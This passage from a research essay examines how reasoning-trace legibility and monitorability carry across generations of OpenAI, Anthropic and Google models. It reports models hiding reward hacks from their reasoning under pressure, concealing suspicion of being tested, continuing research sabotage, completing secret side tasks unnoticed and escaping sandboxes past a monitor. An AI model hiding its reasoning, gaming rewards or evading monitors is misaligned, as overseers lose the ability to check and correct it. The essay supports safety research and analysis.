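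METR also noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested but attributed the test to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. This may not be a simple mistake, because OpenAI says the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. The word "scoreboard" had similarly come to mean a grader. Across the five alignment tests in the metagaming post, "Redwood" was more common than "OpenAI", and in some settings it appeared about 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

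There is less evidence on later models. Two GPT-5.2 traces that OpenAI published with a study of controllability contain none of o3's odd words, but two traces are weak evidence about a model that writes millions. One researcher on the anti-scheming study describes the reasoning of newer models as much closer to the prose of a helpful assistant, and adds that this should raise the suspicion that OpenAI put pressure on the chain of thought.

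OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports Apollo Research's measurements of how much of the reasoning was in non-Latin script, such as Chinese or Russian characters.

| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin script | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,250 |
| GPT-5.2 (a test version) | 0.012% | 8,300 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |

GPT-5.3-Codex's share was 34 times GPT-5's. The foreign words often made sense in context, each replacing an English word in an otherwise English sentence, so a bilingual reader could follow many of them. They appeared more often when the model's reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops. The measure misses switches to languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as Spanish.

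The rise in script mixing can't simply be inherited from GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, since both mixed scripts far less often. Either something changed in the training, or reward training amplified a rare habit. Within about a year, this line of models seems to have kept one unreadable habit for at least one generation and developed another. A company that checked each new model only for its predecessor's odd words would have missed the script mixing.

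### Why the later models might resemble o3

Many outsiders think that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on o3's reasoning traces, either in a cold start or in a late stage of pretraining. This would avoid having to teach a new model to reason from scratch, and it would explain how such specific words reappeared. It remains an inference because OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether GPT-5 learned from o3's reasoning. OpenAI has disclosed that it trains its reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment.

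OpenAI could have filtered o3's traces before training later models on them, but filtering may not work well. A list of banned words would catch "marinade" but not "scoreboard", and if nearly all of the traces contain something odd, a strict filter would leave very little to train on. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied habits that a version of Google's Gemini had picked up through SFT, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. Both came largely from the teacher model that had written the training examples. For some small sets of prompts, the habits disappeared when a different teacher wrote the responses, but remained when the researchers only deleted those examples. The rest of the teacher's text was apparently enough to pass the habits on. If vocabulary behaves the same way, removing the worst of o3's traces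 would not have stopped later models from picking it up.

o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might instead share a base model, as some outsiders suspect. Similar reward training could then have pushed them towards the same words without any of them being trained on another's traces. GPT-5 might even be o3 with further training. In that case, the dialect would have survived because the further training didn't remove it, which is a much weaker test of persistence than passing it on to a new model.

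Similar reward training without a shared ancestor does not explain the vocabulary well. It could explain the metagaming, which OpenAI has also seen increase in more recent training runs, and perhaps a general drift from normal English. But there is no obvious reason why two unrelated models would both use "marinade". DeepSeek's and Qwen's models also went through reward training, and people who have read many of their traces do not report these words. Claude's reasoning is also much more readable.

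Researchers on the anti-scheming study looked for o3's vocabulary in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and did not find it. If OpenAI distilled GPT-OSS-120B from one of its closed models, it managed to remove the dialect and could presumably have done the same for GPT-5. If it didn't, the absence is consistent with any explanation in which models share the dialect because they have a common ancestor. The specific words make some kind of inheritance likely, through either reasoning traces or weights, but the public evidence doesn't show which.

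OpenAI's policy on the chain of thought leaves open why a later model's traces might look clean. The reason could be deliberate pressure, better training examples, or accidental grading. Guan and colleagues write that the company aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on reasoning, which leaves room for some pressure. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, as in deliberative alignment, also shapes the text directly, even though it involves no reward. And OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during reinforcement learning, though it investigated and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely accepts this conclusion, estimating that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would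 otherwise have had.

### GPT-6 Astra and reasoning without text

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the debate moved from what the model writes to how much it writes. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, according to safety researchers, Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Counting odd words in that text would not reveal this problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race toward AI that cannot be monitored.

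Two months later, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which looks at the influence of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. As proxies for monitorability, it uses controllability and how much a model can do with no chain of thought.

Pretraining and architecture affect the first proxy. Base models with lower perplexity, which are better at predicting text, could solve more problems without writing anything down, and some architecture changes had the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the perplexity link and notes that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. Such a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it has less need to write down intermediate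 results.

OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, though it calls both proxies imperfect. This implies that a line of models could keep passing on a perfectly readable style while the prose accounted for less and less of the reasoning.

### Model-written data and the ability to control reasoning

OpenAI found that training on model-generated data can increase controllability, the second proxy, and that reinforcement learning can too. The result on model-generated data is the part of the study closest to the question of what happens when each model learns from the one before.

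Controllability matters to overseers because a model that can reshape its reasoning on request may also be able to reshape it to evade a monitor. An earlier OpenAI study, from March 2026, had been reassuring because the leading models it tested were surprisingly bad at following instructions about their own reasoning, though much better at following those about their answers. Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control, but the gains shrank as models grew. More post-training and longer reasoning both reduced control. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) cut controllability more than tenfold.

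The two studies therefore suggest that reinforcement learning has opposite effects. Both may be right, since the term covers very different kinds of training. RLVR on mathematics rewards correct answers and gives a model no practice in following instructions about how to think. Training on tasks with many detailed instructions might give it that practice, even if the instructions concern only the answer. The November study found only that reinforcement learning *can* increase controllability, but this means developers can't rely on it to keep controllability low.

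None of this shows that model-written data makes reasoning less legible. Suppose an overseer tells a model not to use the word "scoreboard" in its reasoning. A model with little control over its reasoning keeps using the word. A model with more control could replace it with "grader", which makes the trace clearer, or with a private substitute, which makes the trace harder to read. It could also leave out the thought, and the trace would still read well.

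The finished o3 shows why a legibility score can't stand in for a controllability score. Its repetitions make its reasoning less legible, but they look unintentional rather than like an attempt to hide something. A successor trained on carefully edited traces might write much better English and also have more control over what it reveals. Its traces would score higher on legibility than o3's, but an overseer would have less reason to believe they were complete.

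## Claude and Gemini after direct pressure was removed

Anthropic's Claude models come closest to a test of whether a reasoning style lasts after direct pressure on it is removed. Anthropic put some direct pressure on the reasoning of its earlier models, then adopted a policy against doing so, and kept training new models on text that earlier ones had written. Claude's reasoning seems much easier to read than o3's, but this may not show that the style persisted without pressure. Anthropic later found that the reasoning had accidentally remained an input to some of its rewards, and the original pressure seems to have been on what the reasoning contained rather than how clearly it was written.

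### What Anthropic has disclosed

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was the first Claude model with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, every later model up to Haiku 4.5 had the same mode, and users could read the reasoning.

The earliest public evidence of direct pressure concerns Opus 4, from May 2025. METR reviewed Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by this model. A passage of the review, quoted in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, mentions training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning, which Anthropic's unpublished answers to METR's questions had confirmed "to a limited extent". METR says its questions also helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about training methods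 that might make reasoning harder to monitor. Partly because of this pressure, METR thought Opus 4 could be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal.

Anthropic then stopped training on its models' chain of thought, or at least intended to. In December 2025 it added a paragraph to the *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) to clarify that it had continued its practice of "refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". The word "continued" implies that the change came before Opus 4.5, and outside readers date it to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, released in autumn 2025.

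A footnote in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, gives the clearest account of what later models inherited. Early in that model's training, Anthropic used SFT on transcripts from earlier models. Those models had learned in a similar way from still earlier ones, going back to models with "some incentives to minimize harmful content in reasoning strings". Anthropic calls this the main indirect incentive it knows of that affects how Mythos Preview's reasoning looks. Anthropic therefore thinks that pressure on older models' reasoning can reach a new model through the transcripts it trains on.

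But penalizing harmful content doesn't particularly train a model to write clear sentences. If the readable style never depended on that penalty, we would expect it to survive after the penalty ended. The trait to watch for is leaving harmful plans out of the written reasoning, which is a matter of faithfulness.

Anthropic also kept one form of selection, passing some of the SFT data for Mythos Preview through filters that had access to the reasoning. It lists this as an exception to its rule against training on chain-of-thought monitoring. Kirby and colleagues changed how their alien languages developed by filtering only the examples, so this exception could matter for later Claude models.

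### How readable Claude's reasoning is

In Jose's 2025 comparison of 14 models, all the models that had learned to reason through rewards for correct outcomes, except Claude, often wrote illegible traces. R1's bad score probably came from a faulty copy on an outside host, but this is less of a worry for Claude because Anthropic does not release its weights. The comparison covers only older models.

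Impressions from everyday use are weaker evidence, because users may be reading a summary written by another model. According to the Claude 4 system card, quoted in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, a smaller model summarised only about the longest 5% of thought processes, and users saw the rest in full. The Sonnet 4.5 card made a similar statement. Participants in the discussion noticed that the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cards left it out, and one quoted documentation in which Anthropic tells developers that Claude 4 models return a summary. One participant pointed out that Claude's traces are usually much shorter than o3's, which would give Claude less room to fall into repetitive loops.

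The *Alignment Risk Update* provides the best evidence on a recent model. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model solved the problems just as well. If the model had been using a word like "marinade" to stand for a step in a calculation, the paraphrase would probably have lost that step and lowered accuracy. The result makes a private code unlikely, at least in mathematics. The test doesn't measure how hard the reasoning is to follow, since a paraphrase can preserve the meaning of a muddled argument.

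Anthropic is less confident that the reasoning is complete. It expects any leading model to leave out important information at times. It argues that omission puts the model at a disadvantage, because the model then has to do that part of the thinking inside a single pass through its layers. As a small exception, Mythos Preview benefits a little from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning, apparently because it can do other computation while it processes the extra tokens. But this hidden work has to happen almost entirely in parallel, so it can't replace a long chain of dependent steps.

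From its first reasoning model onwards, Claude could write its reasoning in readable English and still usually leave out the hints it had used. For *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with rewards for correct answers and measured its faithfulness, meaning how often it admitted to using hints that the researchers had slipped into questions. Faithfulness rose substantially at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another, even with much more training.

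### Rewards that saw the reasoning

The *Alignment Risk Update* also disclosed that a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved office work, operating graphical interfaces, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

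A grader that receives the reasoning doesn't always put pressure on it. A program that compares a final number with the known solution gives the same reward whether or not it also receives the reasoning. But in some cases a preference model received the reasoning, and anything in the text could have affected its score. If it scored tidy, courteous reasoning higher for the same reasons that it scores tidy, courteous answers higher, it would have rewarded a readable style directly. Some of Mythos Preview's readability might then come from its own training instead of its predecessors' traces.

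Anthropic revised its estimates in a risk report published in August 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes the new figures and treats them as lower bounds, because Anthropic admits it found more leaks after believing that almost all of them were gone. Mythos Preview's figure fell from 8% to 5.1%. The new figure counts exposed episodes "that were trained on", so the difference may come from episodes that Anthropic generated but never trained on.

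The table lists these disclosures in order. "Probable" in the third column means that Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview suggests the model learned from its predecessors' transcripts, though the footnote does not name that model.

| Model and date | Direct pressure on the reasoning | Inherited traces | Evidence of legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Suspected by outsiders | Unclear | Unsummarised traces that users found readable |
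| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Limited, according to METR's review of Opus 4 | Probable | About 95% of traces shown in full |
| Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, autumn 2025 | None intended | Probable | Most Sonnet 4.5 traces shown in full |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Accidental: 0.2% of episodes | Probable | Users' impressions, perhaps of summaries |
| Sonnet 4.6, early 2026 | Accidental: share not given | Probable | Users' impressions, perhaps of summaries |
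| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Accidental: 5.1%, first put at 8% | Yes | Paraphrase test in mathematics |
| Opus 4.7, spring 2026 | Accidental: 1.4% | Probable | Indirect |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Accidental: 0.27% | Probable | Indirect |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Accidental: 2.7% | Probable | Indirect |
| Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, summer 2026 | Outside the August estimates | Probable | Indirect |
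| Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5, September 2026 | Outside the August estimates | Probable | Indirect |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Outside the August estimates | Probable | Indirect |

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report covers the period to 15 July, so its estimates can't show whether Fable 5.2 trained without such leaks. At least through version 5.1, Fable and Mythos models with the same number were the same model with different safeguards (*System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 2026), so evidence about how Mythos 5.2 reasons probably applies to Fable 5.2 too.

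No row in the table meets all four conditions: Anthropic had stopped the direct pressure, trained on older traces, avoided accidents and published a legibility score. The three models from autumn 2025 come closest, but they are only a generation or two away from the models under pressure. In the worked example with two reasoning styles, a slow decay was almost invisible over so few generations.

### Redwood Research's criticism and Anthropic's account

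Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, published before the August figures, counts three incidents. With Opus 4, Anthropic had been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning at all. With Opus 4.6, an earlier error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, but these were concentrated near the end of training, where they might have had a disproportionate effect. The third incident was the error whose extent Anthropic first estimated at 8%.

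Redwood Research mainly criticizes Anthropic's process. It argues that Anthropic should have tightened its checks after the first technical error, and that similar carelessness with more capable models could be disastrous. It suggests looking at 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. With 8% of episodes exposed, such a sample would have a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one exposed episode. Redwood estimates that a few hours' work would have caught the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before it reached Mythos Preview.

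The August estimates weaken that last point. If only 0.2% of Opus 4.6's episodes were exposed, 100 random episodes would include an exposed one 18% of the time. Auditors would have needed about 1,500 episodes for a 95% chance, or a separate check of every type of task. Redwood Research's other suggestion would work better for rare leaks because it can be automated on a large scale. The developer changes only the reasoning in a finished episode and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the reward depends on the reasoning.

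Redwood Research also warns that if Anthropic uses the affected models to start off later ones, the successors could partly inherit their obfuscated thinking. Mowshowitz goes further and thinks the exposures permanently reduce how much anyone can rely on the reasoning of all future Claude models. "Permanently" is too strong, since a developer can go back to older traces or write new ones. But the worry is reasonable, because habits survived in Engels and Nanda's experiments after they deleted the offending examples.

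In April, Anthropic said it did not know how much the error had affected Mythos Preview, but thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. By August, according to Mowshowitz, the company believed that the exposure had substantially damaged monitorability, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. The damage showed up in SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model does an ordinary task while secretly working on a second one. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length, it completed the secret task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models.

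Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessor, which may explain the rise instead. Opus 4.8 would be a useful comparison because its exposure was nearly as low as Opus 4.6's. If Opus 4.8 was also better at hiding secret tasks, its own exposure would be an unlikely cause. Inheritance could still be the cause, since Opus 4.8 may have learned from Mythos Preview's transcripts.

According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, tools that examine a model's internal activity suggested that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this down. An overseer reading those traces would miss the suspicion. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which the model had to continue work that already contained small acts of research sabotage. The final version continued the sabotage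 in 7% of cases, against 3% for Opus 4.6. When it did, its outputs were much more likely to depart from its reasoning. In those cases, an overseer who can read the chain of thought would learn more than one who sees only the output.

Redwood Research conceded that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on the chain of thought, so it did not treat the incidents as typical of the company's safety work. It also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the same mistake, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought too.

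### Pressure that leaks from the answer

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the accidents are not the main reason Claude reveals less of its reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He suspects spillover between Claude's reasoning and its answers. Claude does not distinguish sharply between the two and sometimes thinks in the answer, so training aimed at one could easily change the other.

Experiments confirm that such spillover can happen. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for saying in its output that it had used a certain form of cheating to complete a task. The model also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning, which they had not penalised. The same thing happened even when the suppressed information was relevant to completing the task.

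*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* explains one of the ways this works. Suppose that a model reads a problem *x*, writes a chain of thought *c*, and then gives an answer *y*. It earns a reward *R* for solving the problem and pays a penalty *P* if the answer contains something forbidden. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning then changes the model's weights in proportion to:

(*R* − *P*) × (∇ log *p*(*c* | *x*) + ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*))

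Here *p* is the probability that the model writes the text, and ∇ marks the change in the weights that would make the text more likely. The penalty, *P*, depends only on the answer, but it multiplies both terms. Reasoning that openly discusses cheating is more likely to lead to an answer that admits it, so training makes that kind of reasoning less likely. The proposed remedy, reward targeting, removes *P* from the first term. Training then adjusts the reasoning only according to whether the model solved the problem, while the penalty still shapes the answer. A second remedy has one model write the reasoning and another write the answer, so that the two don't share weights.

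These experiments suppress content, but Korbak and colleagues expect spillover to affect style too. Training Claude to write clear, pleasant answers could therefore keep its reasoning readable, and each new model would relearn the style regardless of the reasoning traces it started from. If so, the pressure on Claude's style never stopped, because Anthropic has always trained its answers.

OpenAI also trains its models to give clear answers, yet o3's reasoning drifted a long way from English, so spillover must be stronger in some models than in others. Greenblatt's observation could explain the difference, but it could also be a result of it. Treating reasoning like an answer increases spillover, which in turn makes a model write its reasoning and answers more alike. He also suggests that inheritance plays a part. The traces used to start training a new Claude model may include cases where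 the older model clearly did some reasoning without writing it down, and the new model could learn to do this more widely.

Spillover could therefore help overseers by keeping the prose clear, but it could also teach the model to leave out whatever would look bad in an answer.

### Control over the reasoning, a second trait

Claude's ability to change its reasoning on request has followed a different course from the readability of that reasoning. In OpenAI's March 2026 study of controllability, Claude models had more control over their reasoning than most models, but newer Claude models had less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of the researchers suggested this was because newer models had gone through more reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which reduced controllability elsewhere in the study. The researcher also suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have had direct pressure on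 its reasoning that later models lacked.

Both are guesses, and Anthropic has not published enough about Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training to decide between them. The decline is at least compatible with a trait fading after the pressure that produced it is removed, even while new models continue to copy old traces. Style and control need not be passed on together. A student model can learn style from any trace, but a trace shows control only if somebody asked the model to reason in a particular way, and few training examples are likely to include such a request. In terms of the alien-language experiments, the transmission bottleneck is much narrower for control than for style.

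OpenAI later found that model-generated data can increase controllability, which makes the decline in Claude more surprising if each model learned from the last. Perhaps the reward training outweighed this effect, or perhaps Anthropic's transcripts were a kind that doesn't produce it.

The decline may also have ended. Anthropic called Mythos Preview's result on SHADE-Arena a modest but notable change in its ability to control what its reasoning contains. On a similar test closer to Anthropic's own use of the model, it scored slightly better or worse than an earlier Opus model, depending on the setting. A version trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse, so refusals were not holding the scores down. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for the task and could not rule out that it was underperforming for some other reason.

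In a December 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe a wider trend. They conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one test, researchers told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Because the models were explicitly instructed to do this, the test doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

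The same tests included a version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards. Researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of episodes. When it did try, it escaped from the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all episodes. Earlier models had succeeded in less than 15% of their attempts. These results make readable reasoning more valuable, since a monitor that sees only actions now misses more, though the test didn't measure readability itself.

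*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its reasoning better than any other current model, and that Gemini models in general do this better than OpenAI's. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because the benchmark for measuring this ability did not exist yet. Other traits could also pass from model to model unnoticed if nobody has thought to test for them.

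### Google's comparison of two training runs

In Claude's history, the effects of direct pressure are hard to separate from those of inheritance, spillover and growing ability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a cleaner comparison, which Cheng quotes. Google analysed a small existing training run, separate from any model it released, in which the reward put direct pressure on the model's thoughts. It then looked at a comparable run made after it had removed the thoughts from view.

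In the first run, signs of reward hacking (earning the reward by a trick instead of doing the task) became 26% more common in the model's solutions. Words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In the comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

A rough calculation suggests that the model hacked more but mentioned it less. If Google's measures all refer to the same set of hacks, a 26% rise would turn 100 hacks, about 11 of them silent, into 126, about 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have increased about fourfold, while the hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Hacking-related words fell much more, by 61%, so the model probably also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned, or described them in milder terms.

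The second run suggests that reward training in general doesn't explain the change. If models simply stopped discussing hacks as they got better at them, the mentions should have declined in that run too. But there was only one small-scale run of each kind, and runs described as "comparable" may still differ in other ways.

Google's result concerns content far more than style, since a model can write clearly without mentioning a hack. The steady rate in the second run also doesn't show that the wording stayed clear, because a model can mention a hack as easily in o3's dialect as in plain English.

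The comparison also doesn't cover the next generation of models. The second run shows what happened without the pressure, but not whether a model that had already learned to leave hacking out of its reasoning would start mentioning it again once the pressure ended. A developer could test this by training a fresh model on the first model's traces, then training it further with rewards that don't depend on its reasoning. If the new model still didn't mention hacking, it would have inherited the omission from text that contained nothing unreadable to filter out.

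## A controlled comparison of imitation and reward training

Google's two runs differed in whether the reward put pressure on the reasoning, while Sullivan and Koller of Saarland University varied the training method. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, from October 2026, they trained the same small models on the same problems with imitation (SFT) and with reward training (RLVR), then compared how well other models could follow the reasoning. They also proved three theorems about how far each method can move a model away from human language.

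One of the paper's examples of mild language drift, from Claude's prose, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. GPT-5's "Ear illusions" is at the other extreme.

### Drift as a distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller define drift with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Take a text that a person might write in response to a prompt, including both the reasoning and the answer. Divide the probability that a person writes it by the probability that the model does, and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the texts that people write. The language drift of a model π is this divergence averaged over prompts *x*:

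LD(π) = average over *x* of KL(*P*_human(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*))

Suppose people word a step one way 90% of the time and another way 10%. A model that uses each wording half the time has a drift of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. A model that matches people exactly has a drift of 0. If a model never uses one of the wordings, the ratio for that wording is infinite, and so is the drift.

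Nobody can calculate the human distribution, so the proofs treat it as fixed but unknown. Drift is averaged only over human texts, so it is high when a model stops writing what people write, and it does not directly measure legibility. A model that writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish otherwise has a drift of only ln 2, or about 0.69, but drift is infinite if a model writes flawless English and never uses some phrase that people occasionally use.

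### Reward training sets no limit

For their proofs, Sullivan and Koller define an RLVR run as any sequence of models in which the expected reward never falls, where a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. They prove that such a sequence can start from any model and reach any amount of drift.

The proof constructs an example by pairing the correct answer to each prompt with the reasoning trace that people are least likely to write. The *n*th model in the sequence produces this pair with probability *n*/(*n* + 1) and otherwise behaves like the starting model. The reward can't fall, because the pair always ends in the correct answer. But every other trace becomes *n* + 1 times less likely, so drift rises by about ln(*n* + 1), which has no upper limit. When *n* is 99, the model writes the unlikely trace 99 times out of 100, and its drift has risen by about 4.6.

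This proof shows that rewarding correct answers permits drift, not that it causes drift. Sullivan and Koller make the same distinction and add that a particular SFT run could drift further than an RLVR run on the same task. Real training is also more constrained than the proof, in which the correct answer can follow any trace. A model that needs its chain of thought to solve a hard problem can't replace it with arbitrary text.

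### Imitation stays near its examples

An SFT run, in the proofs, is a sequence of models whose fit to a fixed dataset never gets worse. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift in such a run has a finite limit. They split it into two parts:

drift = distance from human language to the dataset + how much less likely the model makes human text than the dataset does

The distance to the dataset is constant. The other part can't grow without limit, because the proof assumes that the source of the dataset gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. A model that gave human text almost no probability would therefore fit the dataset badly.

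However, a finite limit can still be very large. It grows with the largest ratio between how likely a text is in human language and how likely it is in the dataset. If people write some text once in a million traces and the source of the dataset would write it once in 10²⁰, the largest ratio is at least 10¹⁴. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, because it ties a model to its examples, and a model that imitates o3's traces can satisfy it while writing in o3's dialect.

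### Whether less drift means less reward

Sullivan and Koller also prove that whatever cap a developer puts on drift, some looser cap allows a higher reward. A model with the highest possible reward always gives the correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, so this model never writes some of the things that people write, and its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of this always-correct model into the best model that the cap allows raises the reward. The mixture must therefore exceed the cap, because no model within the cap earns a higher reward than the best one.

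Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers may be unable to keep advanced models monitorable without making them less capable. The theorem doesn't support this, because the drift can lie entirely in the answers. Suppose that people always reason soundly about a problem but miscopy the final number one time in ten, while a model writes the same traces and copies the number more accurately. The model's drift is 0.14 at 99% accuracy and 0.37 at 99.9%, although its reasoning is as readable as a person's. Capping drift at 1 would still allow about 99.9998% accuracy, so the cap would barely limit the model in this example. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't established how steep the trade-off is in practice.

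They argue that a change in the answers alone still counts as language drift. If a model kept writing typical human traces on a task that people usually get wrong, but gave correct answers, it would be attaching right answers to mistaken reasoning, so its words must have changed their meaning. But a model could instead write sound traces that few people would have thought of. The definition would count this as a large drift, even though readers can often follow reasoning, such as a proof, that they could not have invented.

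The experiments don't test this theorem. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's language-consistency reward as supporting evidence, but in DeepSeek's test that reward reduced accuracy only slightly.

### Thirty training runs on school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller used three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems with worked solutions. They chose the best settings for each model and method, then trained each combination five times with different random seeds.

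The study measured legibility by cutting each trace at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models then predicted which answer the trace was leading to. These models didn't see the question, so they couldn't solve it themselves. A prediction counted as a success if it matched the answer given by the model that wrote the trace, even if that answer was wrong.

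The legibility gap in the table is the RLVR score minus the SFT score, summarised over all cut-off points as an area under a curve. A negative gap means readers found the RLVR traces harder to follow.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, first answer given | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy before training, last answer given | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
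| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, best version from each run | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility gap, versions of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

The gap remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. This comparison matters because SFT made Llama and Gemma more accurate than RLVR did, and a model that solves more problems might also explain itself better.

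It is less clear which method caused the gap, because the comparison includes no legibility score for the untrained model. RLVR may have made the reasoning harder to follow, or SFT may have made it easier by teaching the models to imitate worked solutions written for people. In one trace, an RLVR-trained Llama confuses the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog itself, which the problem never mentions. Sullivan and Koller treat this as a change in what the words refer to, but it could also be an ordinary mistake by a weak model.

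The experiment also can't show how badly larger models drift. The traces were at most 256 tokens long, and none was as illegible as the worst excerpts from GPT-5. Leading models go through far more reward training, which could take them further from English, but they may also tend more strongly towards ordinary language.

### Why Qwen was different

The untrained Qwen model often gave the right answer, then went on to invent and answer further questions. The reward counted only the last answer, so Qwen could raise its reward considerably just by learning to stop. Sullivan and Koller estimate that this explains about two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR. They call this sharpening, meaning that training brings out something the model could already do. Llama and Gemma could rarely solve the problems before training and had to learn something new.

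Sullivan and Koller propose that models develop new language as a side effect of discovering new behaviour. If so, drift will be worst on problems that models can't yet solve and that have few worked solutions to imitate, which are the problems where developers most need RLVR. Their explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. Qwen was also the largest of the three and by far the most accurate from the start. Training one model on problems of varying difficulty would be a stronger test.

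### Separate runs drift in different directions

Sullivan and Koller then replaced the outside readers with the other four runs of the same model and training method. If reward training always pushed a model towards the same dialect, these sibling runs should have read one another's reasoning well. For Llama and Gemma, RLVR siblings read each other's reasoning less well than SFT siblings did, with gaps of −0.17 and −0.09 for the best versions. For Qwen, RLVR siblings did better, with a gap of +0.56. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each Llama and Gemma run drifted in its own direction.

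Sibling models may still share some of the drift. The gaps for Llama and Gemma were smaller with sibling readers than with outside readers, although the two groups of readers also differed in ability. The SFT runs also had an advantage because they had all imitated the same solutions.

If larger models behave the same way, the finding strengthens the case that o3 and GPT-5 share their odd words through inheritance. It also shows that a model used to monitor another may not understand its reasoning, even if both trained on the same tasks.

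### From one dataset to a line of models

The limit on drift under SFT depends on a fixed dataset, but in a line of models, each dataset may come from the previous model. Sullivan and Koller do not consider this case, so the extension below is an inference from their proof, not one of their results.

Suppose that each new model trains only on its predecessor's unfiltered traces, with the same mix of prompts. The distance from human language to the dataset is then simply the predecessor's drift, so:

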